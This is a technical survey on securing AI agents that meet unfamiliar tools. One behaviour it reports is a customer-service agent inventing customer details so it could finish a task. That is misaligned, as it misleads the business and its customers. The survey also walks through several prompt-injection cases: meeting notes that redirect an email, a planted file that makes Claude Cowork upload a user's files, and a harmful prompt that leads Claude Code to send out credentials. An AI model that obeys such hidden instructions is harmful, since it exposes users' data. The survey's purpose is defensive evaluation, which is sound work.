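| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment, no safeguards | 8.0% of attacks |
| Opus 4.5, browser | The same attacker, with improved safeguards | 1.4% of attacks |

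The number of attack attempts can matter more than the model, and a developer cannot calculate the effect of repeated attempts from the success rate of the first. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The actual rate was presumably lower because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

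Opus 5 also does well when attackers can keep trying. In a general prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September system card, reports that resistance to injection has improved further. Anthropic's system-card tests for browser use now include adaptive attackers. A safety case that cites the 0% figure should also give the number of attempts per scenario.

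By the same rule as in the library example, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3/129, or 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. If a million people each ran 20 tasks a day and one task in 1,000 met an attack, the agents would face 20,000 attacks a day, and up to about 465 could succeed. A developer would need a much larger test or other layers of defence to justify a lower figure.

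Real attackers can also use methods that the laboratory did not test. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards in June. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how browser extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. Extensions are add-ons that users install, so testing only hostile web pages would provide no evidence about this kind of attack.

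OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The recent results suggest that developers can make it rare, but any claim that it is rare needs regular retesting as attackers change their methods.

### NEXUS: checking a whole plan

A monitor can also examine several planned steps together. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. Each step in the plan lists the tool, its inputs, the permissions it needs, the kind of effect and whether it is reversible.

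NEXUS checks the plan against nine fixed rules, such as one that flags untrusted input leading to a privileged action. It also searches the inputs for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious addresses. A small statistical model then estimates the plan's risk from features such as its length and the number of irreversible steps. Depending on the results, NEXUS allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user or returns it for revision. It always blocks a plan with two critical problems. If there is only one, it blocks the plan when the estimated risk is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user.

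The whole check takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. Hossain and colleagues wrote 200 difficult plans that avoided the words used in their rules. NEXUS allowed only 19 of the 35 safe plans, which is a false-alarm rate of 46%. Of the 71 plans it should have blocked, it blocked 30, asked the user about 35 and allowed 6. It asked the user about 121 of the 200 plans, so the outcome would often depend on the user's attention.

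NEXUS did much better when the danger was visible in the plan. In a test of prompt injection, it caught essentially all of the harmful plans and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. But it did little better than chance on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often use the same tools. A plan to look up an address and send a letter is the same whether the letter is an invitation or a threat. Based on its published scores, NEXUS flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and 120 of the harmless ones.

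In one test of harm that builds up over several steps, NEXUS without memory missed the dangerous step in all 95 unsafe sessions. When it kept track of the data and permissions the agent had already obtained, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The perfect score is probably optimistic because the researchers wrote these sessions themselves. Still, the result shows why a monitor should not judge each call in isolation, which lets combinations like the lethal trifecta through.

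For an agent that finds new tools, the main limitation is that NEXUS supports only seven tools. Somebody has to specify the effects and permissions of any other tool before the rules can work properly. In one test on outside data, the researchers guessed these properties from keywords. A hostile tool called "format_text" could easily defeat that method, and NEXUS is not designed to protect against tools whose code is malicious. A developer could treat every unknown tool as irreversible and sensitive, but this would produce many more confirmation requests.

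### The Verifier Tax: safety and success on long tasks

A monitor can block bad actions without helping the agent finish the job safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both blocking and safe completion in 2,970 simulated customer-service sessions for an airline and a shop. The agents had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order.

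The researchers compared an ordinary agent with two designs that checked each action before it ran. When the checker rejected an action, the agent could try again, up to three attempts in total. If none passed, the software accepted the last proposal so that the session could continue. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked sessions.

In the shop tasks, the larger of the two models intercepted 94% of rule-breaking proposals when it acted as the checker. Yet the share of tasks its agent completed without breaking a rule rose only from 0% to 0.6%. Total task success barely changed, from 21.2% to 21.5%. Nearly all the completed tasks still involved a violation. Across both models and both businesses, the designs with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the ordinary agent.

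Invented customer details caused most of the larger model's violations in the shop tasks. In one session without a checker, when a customer was reluctant to share personal information, the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's software accepted it. The agent then completed the task, so a simple measure of success would have counted the session as a success.

After a rejection, agents rarely found an acceptable alternative. Sah and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a fixed rule that would reject any customer or order number that does not appear earlier in the session. The rule could also cover new tools if the software can tell which inputs are identifiers.

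The exact rates are probably a poor guide to today's best agents, because the two models had only 9 billion and 20 billion parameters and failed most tasks even without a checker. Stronger models should recover more often. But any agent can succeed safely or unsafely, and a developer should report both, because a monitor's interception rate alone would have made the shop agent look much safer than it was.

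### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor usually examines far more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose that an attacker has caused one action in 10,000, and that the monitor catches 95% of these actions while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million actions:

- Attackers have caused 100, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5.
- The other 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

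The monitor therefore raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are genuine:

P(attack | alarm) = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is caused by a real attack, although the monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the agent tries another approach without asking the user, the false alarm may delay the task by a few seconds. If the software asks the user each time, an agent that takes 600 actions a day would cause about six unnecessary interruptions. If the software blocks the action automatically, the agent could fail some tasks.

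Anthropic's models provide a recent example of safeguards interfering with harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Safeguards against cyberattacks had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic accepts that it will keep blocking some harmless requests because it wants a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

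A safeguard's response can create a weakness. When Fable's safeguards trigger, they can pass the work to a fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on that fallback model. A safety case therefore needs evidence about what the agent does after a safeguard triggers, as well as evidence about the safeguard itself.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they start to accept them without reading. Google's list of actions that need confirmation includes sending messages, changing data, submitting web forms and scheduling events. Pausing before each of these is sensible, but together they could produce many requests.

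Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can run up to 200 tasks a day. Suppose someone uses the whole allowance and each task needs three confirmations, including the one at the start. That makes 600 confirmations, or one every 48 seconds during an eight-hour day. Anyone facing that many is unlikely to examine them all carefully.

Few people will come close to this limit, and someone who orders groceries once a week can reasonably check each step. Google also asks users to complete certain steps themselves, such as final payments, instead of only approving them. A person who enters the payment is more likely to notice a wrong total than someone who clicks "yes".

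Even so, auto browse encourages people to look away. At the launch, a Chrome executive had the agent reorder a jacket and switched to another tab while it worked, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But Google's help page calls monitoring the most important protection and warns that the safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". Users are responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

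A developer can reduce the number of permission requests by asking only about effects that are hard to reverse, and by showing the important facts together, such as the seller, total price and delivery address. For an unfamiliar tool, the software may be unable to identify those facts, and a request such as "Allow optimise_order?" gives the user little basis for a decision.

A safety case should count human approval as a strong safeguard only if tests show that people refuse bad requests under realistic conditions, including when the request is their hundredth of the day.

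### When the planner and the critic share a weakness

Google built both the planner and the critic with Gemini, so the same misunderstanding could affect both. Suppose attacks mislead the planner 2% of the time and the critic misses 5% of bad actions overall. If these failures were independent, an attack would get past both models 0.1% of the time. But if the critic missed half of the bad actions that result from successful attacks on the planner, the rate would be 1%.

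The gate and the critic are only partly independent, because a variant of the critic judges whether each new site the planner requests is relevant. An attack that makes a hostile shop seem relevant could pass both checks. The overlap was complete in the Verifier Tax study, where one model acted as planner, agent and checker in each session.

Chrome's design offers a good partial solution by giving the two models different information. The planner reads the page, while the critic receives only the summary and answers a simpler question. An instruction hidden in a customer review might mislead the planner without affecting the critic, even if the two models were identical.

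The separation is weaker if an attacker can influence the summary, for example through a tool's name, as in the WebMCP-Phalanx tests. Chrome's critic may handle names differently, but its developers would need to test this before relying on the critic for tools that web pages supply.

Using a model from another company as the critic could also help, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. The critic's miss rate on attacks that have already misled the planner would be more useful evidence, because a developer can multiply it by the planner's failure rate without assuming that the two models fail independently.

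## CaMeL: rules on data flow that apply to any tool

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, then applies fixed rules before every tool call. Chrome's critic instead judges what an action means, which may fail when the tool is unfamiliar. The library in the earlier examples needs CaMeL's kind of tracking because its software has to recognise loan records even after a model has reworded them. The rules can cover a tool that nobody has examined, but the developer must decide beforehand what to assume about it.

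### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to give planning and reading to two separate models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program, in a restricted version of Python, that sets out the tool calls. The planner never sees what the tools return.
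2. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address. This model cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
4. Before each call, the interpreter runs the tool's policy, a short function that examines the inputs and their tags and then allows or refuses the call.

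### How a tag stops a leak

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a user who wants to send Bob a document that he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. A simplified program might be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = extract("requested document", notes)
address = extract("Bob's address", notes)
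document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose somebody has hidden an instruction in the notes to give mallory@example.net as Bob's address, and the quarantined model obeys it. The interpreter now holds these values:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Meeting notes | User, Bob |
| name | Meeting notes, quarantined model | User, Bob |
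| address (now Mallory's) | Meeting notes, quarantined model | User, Bob |
| document | File store, name | User, Bob |

The file store also lets Carol read the document. But the program found it using the notes, which Carol may not read, so the interpreter keeps only the readers that both sources allow:

{User, Bob, Carol} ∩ {User, Bob} = {User, Bob}

The email policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. Mallory is not, so the interpreter blocks the call and the document is not sent, even though the quarantined model made the mistake the attacker wanted.

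Willison describes a stricter policy, under which the agent must ask the user before sending email to any address that isn't already trusted. This would also stop the attack, but the agent would have to ask about Bob's real address if the user had not approved it before.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) splits the guarantee into two parts: the agent makes only the tool calls that its program allows, and every call satisfies the policy. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new branch.

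The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request is honest.
- The tools are honest. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that CaMeL trusts tool implementations and does not address tool poisoning.
- The policies are correct and complete. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that developers write a separate policy for each tool, so one bad policy can undermine the guarantee.
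- The interpreter tracks data correctly.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes gaps in CaMeL's data tracking. For example, untrusted text could count as trusted once it was placed inside a longer piece of text. CaMeL also tags a variable only when the program changes it. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and the program changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "rich" and gets no private tag, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. The planner is unlikely, on its own, to write a program that exploits this, but a hostile tool description might lead it to.

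The guarantee can also fail when one agent uses another as a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each ran CaMeL, with the data policies turned off. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A malicious instruction in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the main agent included in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the data to an outsider.

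One proposed solution sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In tests with several agents, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 12.9% without CaMeL. However, a newly found tool may itself be an agent whose owner does not support separate channels.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. In the original CaMeL paper, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

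Later tests found a much higher cost. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run on the full benchmark, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. Garby and colleagues tested the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, using CaMeL and their own agent, Randori:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
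|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, with its own flow rules | 75% | 2 of 432 |

The banking test had only 16 different tasks, so the difference between 67% and 75% could easily be due to chance. Because the models and adaptations also differ between studies, it is hard to say how much CaMeL's policies reduce performance in general, though the loss in this test was large.

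Planning in advance stopped most of the banking attacks even without the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. For instance, a program that only summarises recent transactions would not include a payment.

This protection has an exception. When a user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. With the policies turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions.

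Randori kept more of its usefulness partly because its planner can endorse certain untrusted data, which means marking it as acceptable for a particular purpose. The planner decides this before the agent reads anything from outside. Endorsement makes more tasks possible, but a safety case has to justify each endorsement as an exception.

### Reducing the cost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which is more flexible than CaMeL. Its planner chooses one step at a time and may read untrusted data, but reading it marks everything in the planner's context as untrusted and restricts the planner's later actions. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that developers could use FIDES in the company's Agent Framework.

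Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES in which the planner knows the rules and can plan around them. Using the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole piece of data. If a trustworthy email contains a to-do list with ten consequential tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of each action separately. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but endorsing a malicious email gives it much more power than approving a single action would.

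Better models should make planning easier. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance loss from their method tended to shrink as models became more capable. But the rules will still block forbidden data flows when the model is better, so some of the loss will remain unless developers also improve the rules.

### When a tool appears during a task

CaMeL's planner can prepare for events it can predict. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write programs for using a computer through its screen, with branches for events such as a cookie banner appearing. The programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that lacked this protection.

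A planner cannot write a branch for a tool whose purpose and inputs it does not know. To use such a tool, the agent has to plan again, and the new plan is only as trustworthy as the information the planner receives. A prompt injection in the new tool's description, or in the results so far, could influence the new plan.

A developer could follow FIDES and treat the description as untrusted data. The agent could then make a new plan, but it would need approval for any consequential action in that plan. This would preserve much of the protection but cause more interruptions.

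Girrens and Wang's system has a mode, SPA, that avoids showing tool descriptions to the planner. A model works out from the user's request what kinds of tool the task needs, such as one that finds book reviews. The planner writes a program using these abstract tools, and separate software then matches them to installed tools. If any abstract tool has no match, SPA refuses the request. It does not let the planner try again, because repeated attempts could help an attacker find a plan that passes the checks.

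SPA does the matching before the program starts. To include tools found mid-task, a developer would have to delay matching and check each match when it happened. Matching was already the main cause of failure in this mode with tools available from the start.

AgentDojo probably understates these difficulties. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that require more adaptation. Under attack, the undefended model completed about half the tasks on both benchmarks. Most defences also completed more than 50% on AgentDojo, but on the new tasks every defence that used the same model completed far fewer than the undefended model.

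### Default rules for a tool without a policy

After planning again, the agent still has no policy for the new tool, and MCP provides little help in setting one. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that MCP has no field for the sensitivity of data that a server may receive. It also warns that accepting a server usually means accepting every tool the server adds later. A default rule should therefore apply to each new tool, even when its server has already been accepted.

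Suppose a borrower asks the library's agent to renew whichever of their borrowed books has the best reviews. While working, the agent finds an unknown tool called "find_reviews". The library has three basic options.

If the agent refuses the tool, it tells the borrower that it cannot compare reviews. The library can then claim, as with an allowlist, that no unexamined tool runs.

One rule treats the tool's output as untrusted. The agent can read the reviews, but it cannot use them to choose which loan to renew unless the borrower approves. This protects the renewal from false reviews. However, the rule does not restrict what goes into the tool, so the agent has already sent the titles of the borrower's books to a stranger.

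Strict rules about untrusted data can stop agents from completing useful tasks, because many of those tasks depend on outside information. When Girrens and Wang turned on SPA's flow rules, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53% to 29%, mainly because the rules rejected plans that used outside information in more sensitive actions.

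A policy can treat the tool as a public recipient, which means the agent may send it only information that anyone is allowed to read. The titles come from private loan records, so the interpreter refuses the call. The agent could still look up a title that the borrower typed, if the library treats the request as public. A tool that needs a delivery address or a private document would not work.

The last two options protect against different harms, and a cautious developer would combine them. For any new tool *f* in *U*ₜ, the set of tools that have appeared since approval, the rule would be:

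*f* may receive data *d* only if everyone may read *d*, and the result of *f* is untrusted

This supports the claim that the agent will not send private data as inputs to tools created in the future. The claim depends on the tags being correct and on the tool having no other way to obtain the data. A tool that runs on the user's computer, for example, may be able to read private files directly.

An unknown tool can also return private data, for instance from a customer database. The interpreter therefore needs to treat the tool's results as both untrusted and private. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) gives these worst-case labels to replies from tools on other people's servers, which makes the agent less useful.

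These labels tend to spread. Once an agent has seen sensitive data, everything it produces may count as sensitive too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this label creep.

In one simulation, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls each, with four calls that introduced sensitive data. The share of calls affected by sensitive labels was about 5 percentage points higher when the agents communicated through a central coordinator than when they communicated directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement completely stopped the labels from spreading, so a developer eventually needs a safe way to remove them.

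A person could also review a new tool before its first use. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that reviews a missing permission once and then reuses the decision. Each permission covers a tool, an effect, the permitted inputs and a budget. Reusing decisions would reduce interruptions, but like pinning, it does not show that the tool's code has stayed the same since the review.

### Deriving rules from a hazard analysis

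Even a familiar tool can have the wrong policy if its developer has not thought of the relevant harm. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such harms. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use STPA to look for hazards in how parts of a system interact, including parts that work as intended.

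Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change events and send emails. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent emails a colleague about the change and includes details of the appointment. This happens without any attack on the agent, and each tool works as intended.

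The analysis goes from the people affected to a rule that software can enforce:

1. The developer lists the people affected, who are the user and the other attendees.
2. For each person, the developer identifies something they value and the corresponding loss. The user values privacy and could lose it through a disclosure. The attendees want to hear about changes in time.
3. The developer looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as including private details in an email.
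4. The developer writes a requirement. Here, emails may contain only essential details about the event unless the user authorises more.
5. The developer turns the requirement into a precise rule. The details of an event are private from people who are not attending it, and so is anything derived from them. No email may include data that is private from its recipient.

Attendees have an interest in timely notice, so a rule sets the order of actions. The agent must send each attendee one email immediately after every change to an event.

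Doshi and colleagues then divide actions into four groups. The software blocks some, requires others, allows others without asking, and asks the user about the rest. It would block an email that discloses the appointment, require a notice about the meeting, and allow the first such notice without confirmation. If an email might need to include private information, the software would ask the user.

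They tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches through every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules, but found none once the rules and required confirmations were in place. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people. They tested only a model of the calendar agent with its existing tools, and have yet to build software that enforces the rules on a real agent.

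### Rules about effects instead of tool names

Suppose the calendar agent gains a tool that posts messages to a team channel. A privacy rule that mentions only "send_email" would not cover the new tool, but a rule against sending private data to any tool that writes to outside recipients would cover it, as long as the tool is labeled correctly.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) uses this approach for MCP. A user can let an agent read local files but forbid it to write to outside networks, whichever tools it uses. Kolluri and colleagues similarly find that two general rules are enough for most practical cases, including AgentDojo:

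- A consequential action needs a decision based only on trusted information.
- A tool that sends data out needs either such a decision or recipients who may all read the data.

General rules can therefore replace most rules about named tools when the concern is disclosure, but somebody must still classify each tool. For a browser test, Kolluri and colleagues classified seven of the 12 actions as consequential, including clicking and typing, and five as harmless, including scrolling. Even these labels depend on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues note that the same click could log the user in or delete data.

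Other rules need details about a particular tool. A spending limit has to specify which input contains the price and whether that price includes delivery. The calendar agent's rule about notifying attendees has to specify which tools change events and which send notices.

Labels for data can often come from existing permissions. In Microsoft's example, the permitted readers of an email are the people who sent and received it. An agent can then include Marco in a reply based on that email only if Marco was already allowed to read it.

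Labels for tools are harder to obtain. Doshi and colleagues want MCP to require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A company can probably rely on such labels for its own tools. For tools on an open market, Doshi and colleagues suggest using trusted vendors or requiring independent certification, and perhaps eventually checking some labels against the tool's code. Until then, as with WebMCP's labels, a publisher's label should only be able to tighten the default rule.

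A model can also write the rules. Before the agent begins a task, *Sapien* (2026) has a model write a policy for it from the user's request and the tools' documentation. This saves work, but a policy based on false documentation could permit what the attacker wants. The model would also have to write a new policy for any tool that appears later, and the default rule would still be needed until it did.

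### Harm without a forbidden flow

Some harmful actions satisfy every rule about data. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had endorsed the file because the user wanted the agent to follow it, so the rules allowed the payment. Without endorsement, the agent would have refused both the attacker's payment and the genuine one.

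An attacker can also influence which of several permitted actions the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put fake cookie banners inside adverts. The agent's program already included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent could click the advert and open the attacker's website.

An agent can also cause harm by leaving out a step, even if no data goes to the wrong place. For example, a security agent might open a ticket about an attack but never pass it to the people who need to respond, so the attack continues. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check a program for such omissions before it runs. Their software can reject a program that opens a ticket without later closing it, and have the planner correct it.

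Flow rules also do not prevent an agent from misunderstanding the user, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge. Like Chrome's limit on sites, these rules would allow the agent to order fifty shirts when the user wanted one.

Finally, a tool can cause damage unrelated to its inputs or results. An unknown tool called "tidy_folder" could receive only public text, delete the user's files and return a harmless message. CaMeL would tag the message as untrusted, but only after the files were deleted. Preventing this requires limiting what the tool's code can access.

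## Sandboxes around tools whose code is untrusted

A sandbox can limit what a tool's code can access while it runs, which data-flow rules like CaMeL's cannot do. In a sandbox, the "tidy_folder" tool from the previous section could still delete files, but only those the sandbox lets it change.

### The argument from containment

Write *R* for everything that a sandbox lets a program reach, and *D*(*R*) for the worst harm that a program could do with that access. Then for any tool *f* that runs inside:

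harm(*f*) ≤ *D*(*R*)

The limit doesn't depend on the tool's name, description or purpose, so it covers tools that nobody has examined. It also holds if a prompt injection misleads the model. The developer has to show that the tool runs inside the sandbox, that the sandbox enforces its limits, and that *D*(*R*) is acceptable.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, proposes sending all of a cloud agent's tool calls through a single gateway that applies fixed rules. One such rule allows a single refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. If a shop has 200 orders of $40 each, the agent can refund at most $8,000, whatever instructions it has read. Brooker adds that the tools themselves must not have unexpected side effects. A developer cannot assume this about an unknown tool, so the tool's code needs a sandbox too.

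Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain more access. Asking people to approve each action did not reliably limit the damage, because of approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate alone does not prove that users were careless. A sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%, because users no longer had to approve commands that stayed inside it.

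A sandbox can also stop attacks that a model has no reason to resist. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a detector for prompt injection would have found nothing unusual. A sandbox that hid the file or blocked the address would have prevented the theft.

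### What current sandboxes block

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both use the operating system to restrict the commands they run. The restrictions extend to any program that a command starts, so a script that the agent wrote a minute ago has the same limits as a familiar program. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe these settings for agents on a user's own computer:

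| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The current workspace |
| Network access for commands | No sites at first, with a decision on each new one | Off until the user enables it |
| Calls to MCP tools | Outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules | Approval if the tool declares certain side effects |

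Both sandboxes also protect some files inside the folders that commands can change. For example, a command cannot rewrite Claude Code's settings to give itself more access next time.

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including saved credentials. The user can block access to particular files or, in some cases, mask them so that the command receives a placeholder instead of the real access key. When the command contacts an approved site, software outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key. A malicious script can then use the key at that site but cannot see it.

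The cloud version of Codex separates setup from the agent's work. During setup, OpenAI's software can use the internet and any secrets the user has configured, for instance to install programs. It then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

Users can loosen these sandboxes in several ways. In Claude Code, they can allow access to more folders and sites, or list commands that always run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, which requires approval under the usual settings but not in one permission mode. Codex has a mode with no sandbox and no approvals, which OpenAI does not recommend. What the agent can reach therefore depends on the settings in use, so a safety case has to specify them.

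When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company lets it contact expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

### Which new tools run inside

Whether the containment argument applies to a new tool depends on where its code runs:

- A script that the agent writes and runs as a command is inside the sandbox.
- An MCP server on the user's computer is outside Claude Code's command sandbox and has the user's full access, unless somebody encloses it separately.
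- A service on another company's computers is outside any sandbox that the agent's developer controls.

A user who turns on Claude Code's sandbox and then connects an unfamiliar local server may have no protection from that server's code. The user can close this gap by running all of Claude Code, along with its servers, inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

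Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, originally ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved them out because they were harder to audit there and could break when the virtual machine changed, and because some needed to work with programs on the user's computer. Cowork now treats a local server like any other software that a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. A safety case for Cowork therefore cannot use the virtual machine as evidence about those servers.

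For tools outside its sandbox, Codex relies partly on the tools' own labels. It always asks for approval when a tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only, which is a sensible way to handle contradictory labels. But a tool with no labels about its side effects may not trigger a request.

### What still passes through permitted channels

Write *F* for the files that a program can read and *N* for the network destinations that it can contact. Unless something also checks the content, the sandbox permits every combination in:

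*F* × *N*

A program can send any file it can read to any destination it is allowed to contact. For example, a program that can read the whole computer and contact one site can send that site anything on the computer. If the program can't read any files or can't contact any destinations, no file can leave this way.

Most useful agents need both files and a network connection. Anthropic warns in its comparison of sandboxes that any design with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read. The developer can still claim that files outside *F* won't leave and that no data will go to destinations outside *N*, but these claims require reliable enforcement. Claude Code's standard network filter checks only the site name that a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.

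Access to a correctly identified destination can still be too broad. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed those connections. An outside report then described an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was on its list.

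Anthropic concluded that approving a site means approving everything a program can do there. It now checks that requests to its servers carry a credential from the user's own session, and it rejects the attacker's key. The permission therefore covers one account instead of the whole site. A developer would need a similar check for every other service where anyone can open an account, such as GitHub, where a program could publish private code in somebody else's project.

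### The Brown design for unknown tools

A sandbox around a whole server applies the same limits to every call, but a file tool may need to edit a settings file in one task and should not have access to it in the next. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Brown University propose smaller sandboxes inside the tool, combined with an analysis of its code.

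The researchers' main example is a tool called "write_file". Its description says only that it writes content to a file, but its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a usage-tracking service. The researchers added this reporting code to a tool from a real MCP server to imitate a recent leak in OpenClaw. Sending this data might not matter for an open-source project, but a company with secret code may not want to share any information about its files.

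The proposed system works as follows:

1. The tool's developer runs an analyser on the code. It considers every way the program could run and lists the possible effects. For "write_file", it finds a file write and a network transmission that depends on the content.
2. The developer wraps effects such as the file write in small sandboxes. Each accepts limits that the client sends with a call. The analyser then checks where the code uses these sandboxes and whether it could alter the limits.
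3. When a client connects, the server sends a summary of the tool's effects.
4. Before each call, the client compares this summary with the policy for the current task. It refuses the tool if an effect without a sandbox would break the policy. Otherwise, it sends the call together with its limits, such as "write only in the project folder".
5. As the tool runs, the small sandbox checks the actual file path and stops any write outside that folder.

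In an open-source project, the client might let "write_file" send its usage report and limit only the file write. In a proprietary project, the policy could forbid network transmissions, so the client would refuse to run "write_file", even though there was nothing about the network in the tool's description.

The analysis and the sandboxes compensate for each other's weaknesses. The analyser runs before the call and cannot determine which path the model will choose, so without a sandbox the client would have to refuse every tool that might write in the wrong place. A sandbox can check the actual path, but a careless developer could forget to put one around an effect, and the analyser finds such omissions.

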